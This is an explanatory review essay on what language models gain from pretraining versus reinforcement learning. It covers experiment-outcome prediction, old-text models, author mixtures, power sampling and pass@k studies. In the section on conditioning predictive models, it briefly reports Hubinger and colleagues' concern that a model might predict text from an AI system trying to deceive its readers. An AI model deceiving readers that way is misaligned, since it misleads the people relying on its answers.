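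The comparison with people covered 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is only seven pairs, and the margin of error on the system's score is about 14 percentage points either way. Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact would have given 60%. The result is suggestive, but far weaker evidence than the 77%, which has no human comparison.

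The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, which suggests that it had not simply learned to favor new methods because papers usually report that their own method beats older ones. It also did not favor losing ideas when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to them. To rule out the possibility that the system had already seen the results, Wen and colleagues also tested it on 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, and it scored 63.6%.

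In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models predicted how much a change would help, not just which idea would work better. Models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and the researchers ran them. Five models, with no extra training, then predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. It got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

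The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better. The results were new, but the tasks came from past public competitions, and the models may have read how other people solved them. But longer reasoning helped the strongest models, raising the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 at its lowest setting to 0.49 at its highest. This is some evidence that they were working out part of the answer rather than only recalling what usually works.

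*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examined what limits such predictions, using more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings. Giving models the lessons of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their rankings of new ideas and the true rankings by 0.27. This could improve the rankings more than switching to another model or reasoning for longer. Models seem to lack some of the specific facts they need, which a research team learns by running experiments.

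### Models trained only on old text

A more ambitious test would train a model on text from before some date and check whether it anticipates later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, was trained on English text from before 1931. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, drew attention to Hassabis's question in a post about Talkie.

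Developers can't run this test by telling a current model to forget what happened after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears only indirectly on the question. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that training a model from scratch on old text is the only method guaranteed to avoid the problem.

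Even training only on old text doesn't always keep later knowledge out. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie can correctly name the US president in 1936. Scans of old books often include modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and post-training can add more recent knowledge if a modern model writes or grades the examples. For their own model, TypewriterLM, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues filtered 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also restricted the answers used in post-training to words from the old documents, apart from a short list of common function words.

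To check the cut-off, they measured the model's loss on short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The loss rose for events after 1913, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed fairly flat. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese text from before 1840, urges caution about this kind of check because loss also rose for later years in other models of old text, including one whose training data contained the history used as the test. A rise in loss therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model knows nothing of later events.

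These models are also weak. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM got 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than either, got 51.6%. Modern wording and later science account for some of the gap, but the historical models also had far less text to learn from. The failure of a model that struggles with school science to discover relativity is weak evidence about whether a stronger one could.

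The GPT-1900 project focuses on physics. Its standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so the developer also trained a version on older text alone. Another card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes further training on physics texts, followed by reinforcement learning. If a model trained this way arrived at a discovery made after 1900, researchers would still have to determine how much of the result came from predicting old text and how much from reinforcement learning.

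## Why a good predictor may still write average answers

A base model may have learned enough to answer a question correctly and still write a wrong answer, because it continues a text as the author probably would, including the author's mistakes. A model may therefore have learned more in pretraining than its typical answers show.

### A mixture of possible authors

Text rarely tells the model exactly who is writing, so an ideal predictor has to infer the likely author from what the text says and how. Its probability for an answer is

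P(answer | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(answer | author, context),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. In Abreu and colleagues' analysis, each writer's share depended on the subject. Here it depends on everything in the text so far, including the spelling and the tone.

Suppose the style of a question suggests a novice with probability 0.7 and an expert with probability 0.3, and that novices answer such questions correctly 40% of the time and experts 90%. At a temperature of 1, the model is right with probability

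0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

If a different context raises the probability of an expert to 0.9, the model is right 85% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new. The new context has to raise the odds of an expert over a novice from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21. A few correctly used technical terms might be enough.

The model's own words also become part of the context. A mistake makes another more likely, because mistakes are more typical of novices than of experts. Suppose an answer takes several steps, and novices get each step right 40% of the time and experts 90%. If the model starts with the first context and gets the first step wrong, the probability that the writer is an expert falls from 0.3 to 0.07, and the chance of getting the next step right falls from 55% to 43%.

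A low temperature works like a vote, because it favors the most likely answer. It would help in the first context, where 55% of answers are right, but it would hurt if the context made it 90% likely that the writer was a novice and all novices made the same mistake.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, which a real network may only approximate. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues from a survey of earlier research that language models do something similar. He says a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and that these inferences influence what it writes next.

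Developers often test base models with a few worked examples in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, finds that the quality and length of these examples can substantially change reasoning scores. On a set of competition mathematics problems, longer examples generally led to better scores. Good examples may suggest a more capable author, but long ones also help in a different way, by getting the model to write out more steps. On harder problems, the model's developers left the examples out because they can limit how long a model reasons.

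### A chess model that estimates its players

Chess allows a cleaner test because the players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games, which included the moves but not the ratings. He trained a probe, similar to those used on Othello-GPT, to predict from a network's internal activity whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, which has 50 million weights, and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size. Some of the information is therefore easy to extract from the moves, but training made much more of it available.

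A probe can't show whether the network uses the information. To test this, Karvonen averaged the network's activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding this difference to the network's activity should make it continue the game as stronger players would, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. He had the network play 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300, and counted a draw as half a win.

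From the normal starting position, the network scored 69.6% without changes, 72.3% with the difference added and 11.9% with it subtracted. Karvonen also started games from positions reached by 20 random moves. The network scored only 16.7% from these positions, but adding the difference raised its score to 43.2%. Random moves look like the play of very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The network had apparently been continuing these games as a weak player would, although it could play much better.

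The adjustment recovered about half of what the network lost on the random positions. Part of the remaining loss is probably due to the positions, which were unfamiliar and sometimes already bad for the network. The drop to 11.9% is weaker evidence because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play badly, though Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves were still legal. He also tried several settings and reported the best results, so the small gain from the normal starting position is less certain.

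Karvonen suggests that this gain was small because the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the network's own level. In terms of the formula, the network's predictions already assumed a player stronger than itself, and its score depended on how well it could predict such a player's moves. Assuming a better author improves a model's output only as far as the model can imitate that author.

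### Asking for an author who doesn't exist

If naming a better author in the prompt leads to better answers, a user could ask the model to write as an author better than any person. Sutskever's conjecture about an imaginary person of great insight depends on this working. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why it might fail even if the model has the ability. In its account, a prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and how the text would continue. If nobody alive could write a superhuman answer, a page that is supposed to contain one probably contains something else.

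It may be fiction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that *The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)* could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' joke. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

It may also be what an ordinary expert would write. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model announced a full solution and then promised a set of principles and strategies. They couldn't tell whether this was the best it could do. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so its answers are only a rough guide to how a base model would respond.

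Finally, the model may predict text written by an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from top human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a program by 2022. This helps in chess, because a model can learn from the games of programs such as Stockfish. In a subject where no superhuman system has published anything, the model's prediction of what one would write can only be a guess. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model might predict the output of a system that tries to deceive its readers.

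Since 2023, AI systems have solved Olympiad problems at the level of a gold medallist, and later models can learn from their published solutions. A model prompted to answer as an exceptional mathematician could then draw on real examples from its training data, but it would no longer have learned its ability from human text alone.

Another idea is to ask the model for text from the future, when people may know more. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. Its answers were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction. They suggest labelling all training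 text with its date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a reliable site in a later year.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts could safely draw out anything a conceivable person or group of people could do, but not more, which would still be far above what the average person can do. They advise against asking for much more than a model can deliver, since this makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI without improving the answer. A developer could instead make the prompts gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers stop improving.

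### Choosing among whole answers

Developers can also leave the prompt alone and change how they sample from the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose a method that favours answers the model considers probable as a whole. The probability p(x) of a whole answer x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du raise it to a power α and rescale:

new probability of x = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

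where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. They found that an α of 4 worked best.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the same operation to each token separately, and Karan and Du note that people often assume the two methods are equivalent. Suppose 40% of writers solve a problem by factoring and all write the same correct solution. The other 60% begin by expanding, then split evenly among three different mistakes, so each wrong answer has a probability of 20%. With an α of 4, the correct answer gets

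0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) = 84%.

At a temperature of ¼, the model first has to choose between factoring and expanding, and it factors with a probability of only

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 16%.

Sharpening whole answers raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 84%, while lowering the temperature reduces it to 16%. A low temperature makes expanding more likely at the first step because more writers begin that way, even though each answer that expanding leads to is less likely than the correct one.

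Nobody can calculate the new probabilities directly, because that would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them by trial and error. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The procedure compares the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one, but sometimes accepts a less probable one to avoid getting stuck. After ten attempts, the model adds another block and repeats the process.

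The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, as the percentage of problems it solved in a single attempt. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

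| Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-answer sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

The unchanged base model could thus do much better at mathematics and programming than it does with ordinary sampling. Most of the improvement came from low temperature alone, and whole-answer sampling added another 8 to 10 points on these two tests. On GPQA it added 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Karan and Du also drew many answers to each MATH500 problem from a mathematical version of the model and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Plain sampling caught up as the number of answers grew, so the method seems to find solutions that the model would occasionally write anyway.

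The method takes a lot of computation, because the model generates nearly nine times as many tokens as for an ordinary answer. A later paper, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), reports a version that is over ten times faster and keeps the improvement in reasoning. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate answers in parallel. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and was 7 to 40 times faster.

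### Why the most probable answer isn't always the best

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, confirm the gain but dispute the explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, they measured 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with the method from *Power-SMC*, almost exactly what Karan and Du found. But they show that this faster method doesn't come close to sampling from the intended distribution. In one run with 64 candidates, the final answers had only six different beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which kept the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers after every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0%.

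Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the intended distribution more closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving very short answers, because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. The approximate methods avoid this problem only because they are inaccurate. Closer matching did help a version of the model that had been through post-training, which may have taught it how long an answer should be. That version scored 78.4% on MATH500 with closer matching and 76.9% with the faster method. On a weaker model, closer matching did worse than the faster method.

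Favouring probable answers can also make a model less accurate when the right answer can be written in several ways. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, 60% of writers named Canberra, in two equally common wordings, and 40% wrote "Sydney". With an α of 4, the chance of a correct answer falls from 60% to 39%, because the method weights each complete text separately, even when two of them give the same answer.

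Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this problem in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight answers per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then combined the answers either with equal weights or with weights that favoured the more probable texts. Favouring probable texts lowered the score in seven of nine pairings of model and test. In the worst case, on contest mathematics problems, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single answer.

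That case was unusual, because in seven of the nine combinations, favouring probable texts did better than taking a single answer. A text's probability therefore usually gave some indication of whether it was right, though counting how many answers agreed was more informative in most cases. Yang and colleagues reweighted existing answers without drawing new ones, and their models had been through post-training, so their results are less direct evidence about base models.

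These methods rely entirely on the model's own probabilities, so they cannot distinguish a correct answer from a popular mistake, such as the superstition about broken mirrors. Karan and Du's gains came in mathematics and programming, where there are many ways to go wrong and correct solutions often resemble one another. Reinforcement learning can improve a model further in these subjects because it can check whether an answer is right.

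## Hard reasoning tasks: what pretraining supplies and what reinforcement learning adds

According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), by 2022 the best language models scored above the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks in subjects such as linguistics, chemistry and social behaviour. The models were not trained on these tasks and were only given examples in the prompt.

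Suzgun and colleagues then gathered the tasks on which people were still ahead, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how. They left out tasks with many subtasks, few examples, no human scores or no simple way to mark the answers. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the human raters' average score. The remaining 23 tasks became BIG-Bench Hard.

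The tasks were selected because they were hard for models, and people may find them easy. One is evaluating logical expressions such as "not (true and false)", and another is working out dates. The human average also includes the scores of any raters who hurried, so a careful adult could probably beat it. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM still scored below that average when they had to answer directly, without a chain of thought.

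BIG-Bench Hard then served for years as a standard test of general reasoning, until it became too easy for newer models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, points out that models could solve some of the old tasks with shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands included exactly three of a certain type. Most tasks also took only a few steps of reasoning, because their creators had designed them for the models of the time.

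### Scores in late 2026

Current systems do far better on much harder tests. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 96.0% for its new model. An unsigned web page, insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), gives 69.7% for experts with doctorates. All six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, so the test now barely distinguishes them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it under "Legacy Evaluations".

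GPQA Diamond tests knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model has read far more science than any person. ARC-AGI-3 depends much less on knowledge. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out each game's goal and rules by experiment. People have solved every game, though one person might not be able to solve them all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This is one of the most direct comparisons between a language model and a typical person on an unfamiliar problem.

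OpenAI also claims that Astra helped produce a new mathematical result. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186.

Newer systems have overtaken Astra on some tests. 24tv.ua's *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Astra scored 57.2%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 68.1% for Astra. OpenAI's figure for Astra on the same test was 64.6%, so small differences between published scores may not reflect real differences in ability.

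A model that scores well on hard problems may still lack good sense about simple ones. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but most people are good at working out what someone wants.

None of these scores measures how much a model learned from predicting text. OpenAI says Astra combines advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The software around the model also affects scores. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

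### Many attempts at the same problem

Open models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare a base model with a version of the same model after reinforcement learning. They often use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

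1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance on each attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt, while the version after reinforcement learning always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained version scores 60% and the base model averages 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all 100, while the trained version still solves 60.

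Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program rewards only correct answers. For mathematics, they used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models beat their base models on every test. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

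In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. The model got better at problems it could already solve but lost the ability to solve some others.

Yue and colleagues also looked for solutions that only the trained models could produce. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the more probable of its own, so it could plausibly have written them itself. This second check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

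Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, but this accounts for only part of why it does worse than the base model when given many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still did worse.

They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and doesn't teach it new ways to reason. Karan and Du's sampling method fits this view, since it got much of the same improvement without any training. But distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, produced a model that was well ahead of its base model at every value of k.

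### Ability, luck or memory

One correct answer among 256 attempts may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. A model that could narrow the answer to 100 equally likely numbers would guess correctly at least once 92% of the time without solving the problem.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The trained models did so for 23 of 25 on GSM8K and four of six on AIME 2024.

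A model is unlikely to produce a sound chain of reasoning by luck. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices between two steps that look equally good to the model. Guessing would get all of them right about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. The model must already favour the right steps at most points. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because the code has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on these problems, but the starting models in their programming experiments had already had some post-training, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning more than about the loss.

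Memorization is harder to rule out. The 2024 contest took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model's training data may have included solutions to the contest problems. A partly memorized solution could look just like a rare success at reasoning, since the model would reproduce it correctly only once in many attempts.

Even when a base model's success at large k is genuine, it needs something else, such as an answer key or a set of tests, to pick out the right answer. People don't usually count that as being able to solve a problem. A student who handed in 256 solutions without knowing which one was correct would not get the marks. So pass@1 is the fairer measure for comparing a model with the average person. Pass@k helps show which part of the model's training the ability came from.

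### Making old skills reliable or adding new ones

Several later studies support Yue and colleagues, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when it could sample 64 answers to each. Even with a single sampled answer, it was right 23.5% of the time. Much of what the model learned from reinforcement learning was how to lay out its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

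Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that base models can already carry out individual complex reasoning steps after pretraining. In that study, reinforcement learning made a 32-billion-weight model's answers longer and more accurate.

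Other researchers dispute that the base model sets a limit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the dispute, cites work in which models, after reinforcement learning, produced solutions that their base models lacked. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities, because the score combines the problems a model learns to solve with those it stops solving. The paper reports that when the model was retested during training on problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, it solved some of them.

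Chance could account for part of this result. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256, and it may well succeed in the next 256 without further training. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, and the trained model's pass@256 exceeded the base model's on difficult tests. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from how developers usually run this training rather than from a limit on what it can teach.

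*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests how a model can lose solutions. If a model solves a problem by an unusual method in 2% of attempts, and training samples eight answers, there is an 85% chance that none of them uses the method, in which case training can't reward it. Training may then commit the model to a wrong approach before the right one turns up. According to the paper, such losses should occur mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely, since there is little to lose on problems it can't solve at all.

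Making old skills more reliable can also amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a base model gets each step right 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 98%. On a 60-step problem, the base model's chance of success is 0.8^60, or about 1.5 in a million, so it would almost certainly fail in all 256 attempts. The trained model's chance is 0.98^60, or about 30%. Both sides of the dispute could then be right, because the trained model has learned no new kind of step but can solve problems that the base model almost certainly couldn't in any practical number of attempts.

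*Select and Improve* (2026) found, in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled which strategies a model knew, that reinforcement learning extended the strategies from earlier training but didn't add a missing one. The researchers first trained one model on worked examples of forward reasoning, one on examples of backward reasoning, and one on a random mix of the two. Some problems suited forward reasoning and others suited backward reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped the two single-strategy models apply their strategy to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and they made essentially no progress on problems that suited the other strategy. The model that knew both strategies learned which one to use for each type of problem and did much better.

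The models in these studies are small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually let a model solve problems its base version can't. The studies' results can't show how Astra became able to help with a new theorem about primes. To find out, someone would have to give Astra's base model the same problem many times and check whether any attempt contained the main idea.

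### Does pretraining set the ceiling?

Yang (2026) makes the strongest claim for pretraining in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation. He argues that post-training cannot draw out an ability that a model didn't acquire in pretraining, so pretraining sets "the true ceiling on model performance". His evidence is s1-32B, which he and his co-workers made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate written reasoning on just 1,000 questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

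The table gives his figures as percentages. The third model imitated reasoning on 800,000 examples, and o1-preview was OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
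| o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and about half of these had wrong answers, which suggests that the model learned a way of working rather than facts or results. Yang concludes that the model could already reason and only had to learn to write out its reasoning.

This is good evidence that the model had much of the ability before it was trained on the 1,000 examples, but it doesn't show that all of it came from predicting human text. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training. The reasoning it imitated came from Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google model built to reason at length, so it may also have picked up habits that Gemini learned in its own post-training. This is plausible because Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model extends what a small one can do.

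The experiment puts a lower limit on the ability the model already had, but it doesn't show a limit on what further training could add. The table gives some reason to doubt that 1,000 examples exhausted the model's potential, because a model of the same size trained on 800 times as many examples solved almost 50% more AIME problems.

### Go without human games

Go shows that a system can play far better than people with no pretraining on human data. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues compared it with a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it, much as one would expect from the chess models that learned from Lichess games.

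In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level". But they think imitation probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because new theorems and scientific discoveries aren't in the data. They note that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

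Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained to copy human thought will inherit its mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might explain it in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by making hypotheses and testing them. For the same reason, Silver and Sutton object to reinforcement learning in which people judge the answers, since a system can't discover a better strategy if the judges fail to recognize it. They prefer rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

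Their argument leaves out how a system gets started. In Go, even random play produces a winner, so every game gives some information about which moves are better. But a network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has only a one in 125 trillion chance of producing a particular three-token answer. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, and the network has nothing to learn from.

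Reinforcement learning needs correct answers to learn from, and pretraining makes the model able to produce them. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts in one pass through the data. A model that solved such problems once in a million attempts would have less than a 2% chance of a single success in that pass. Their model started with a success rate of 26.1%, which gives more than 4,000 correct answers to learn from.

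Silver and Sutton's own history of the field supports this reply. They say that systems trained by trial and error in simulations mastered games but not open-ended real-world problems, while systems trained on human data gained a much wider range of skills. Their main recent example also combines both kinds of training. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program checking each one, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

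Silver is now trying to do without human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in his new company, describes a plan to train systems by reinforcement learning without pretraining. If these systems learned to prove theorems as well as current language models do, that would refute the claim that pretraining sets the ceiling for reasoning, but a model pretrained on human text might still be able to get just as far.

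## Facts and skills that people leave unwritten

Pretraining can teach a model only what its training text gives evidence of, and some facts leave no evidence in text. If people in a mirror image of our world used the word "left" for the side we call right, they would write exactly what we write, including that most people are right-handed and that the heart lies slightly to the left. A model trained only on text could therefore answer written questions about left and right, but it could not learn which side each word refers to.

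The expected loss of a model Q, H(P) + KL(P‖Q), depends on the world only through P, the distribution of text. If two possible worlds produce the same P, every model has the same expected loss in both, so training can't favour the true one. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a precise version of this limit for the meanings of sentences. Text probabilities determine whether a relation such as contradiction holds between two sentences if and only if every pair of interpretations of the language that disagree about the relation give different probabilities to at least one text.

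In principle, a model can learn an unwritten fact even if the fact makes only a slight difference to what people write. Suppose a phrase appears on 20 of every million web pages if the fact is true and on 10 if it is false. If the fact is true, a model that predicts the phrase at the lower rate has an extra loss of about 0.000006 bits per page, which adds up to about 5,600 bits over a billion pages. If the phrase is equally common either way, the extra loss is zero however many pages the model is trained on.

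A model can still guess a fact correctly when the text gives no evidence about it. Perhaps nobody has written about a particular shopkeeper's spleen, and people would write the same things about her if she had none. A model that has learned that people have spleens would say she has one, and would almost certainly be right. But it would wrongly give the same answer about one of the few people who have no spleen.

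### What people find too obvious to say

People leave many facts unstated because everyone knows them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. The United States had about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash in 2006, but the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. People leave out what their readers can infer, and they prefer to write about what interests them. An early AI system called Cyc concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database contained only famous people from that time.

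Obvious facts often leave traces, though. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually do. Gordon and Van Durme recommend extracting knowledge from such sentences, which a language model is trained to predict anyway. They also think people never state some basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. A language model could learn even this, because stories rarely put a character in Paris and Tokyo on the same afternoon, and a model that predicted otherwise would have a higher loss.

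Researchers have used colours to test how well models pick up such traces. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that people are less likely to mention an object's colour if the object has one typical colour. In Google's collection of digitized books, for example, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models to choose the typical colours of 521 objects from a list of 11. For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, picking the colour that most often came before the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa, a small model, scored 42.9%. When the prompt included five examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 19.7% and the largest 82.3%.

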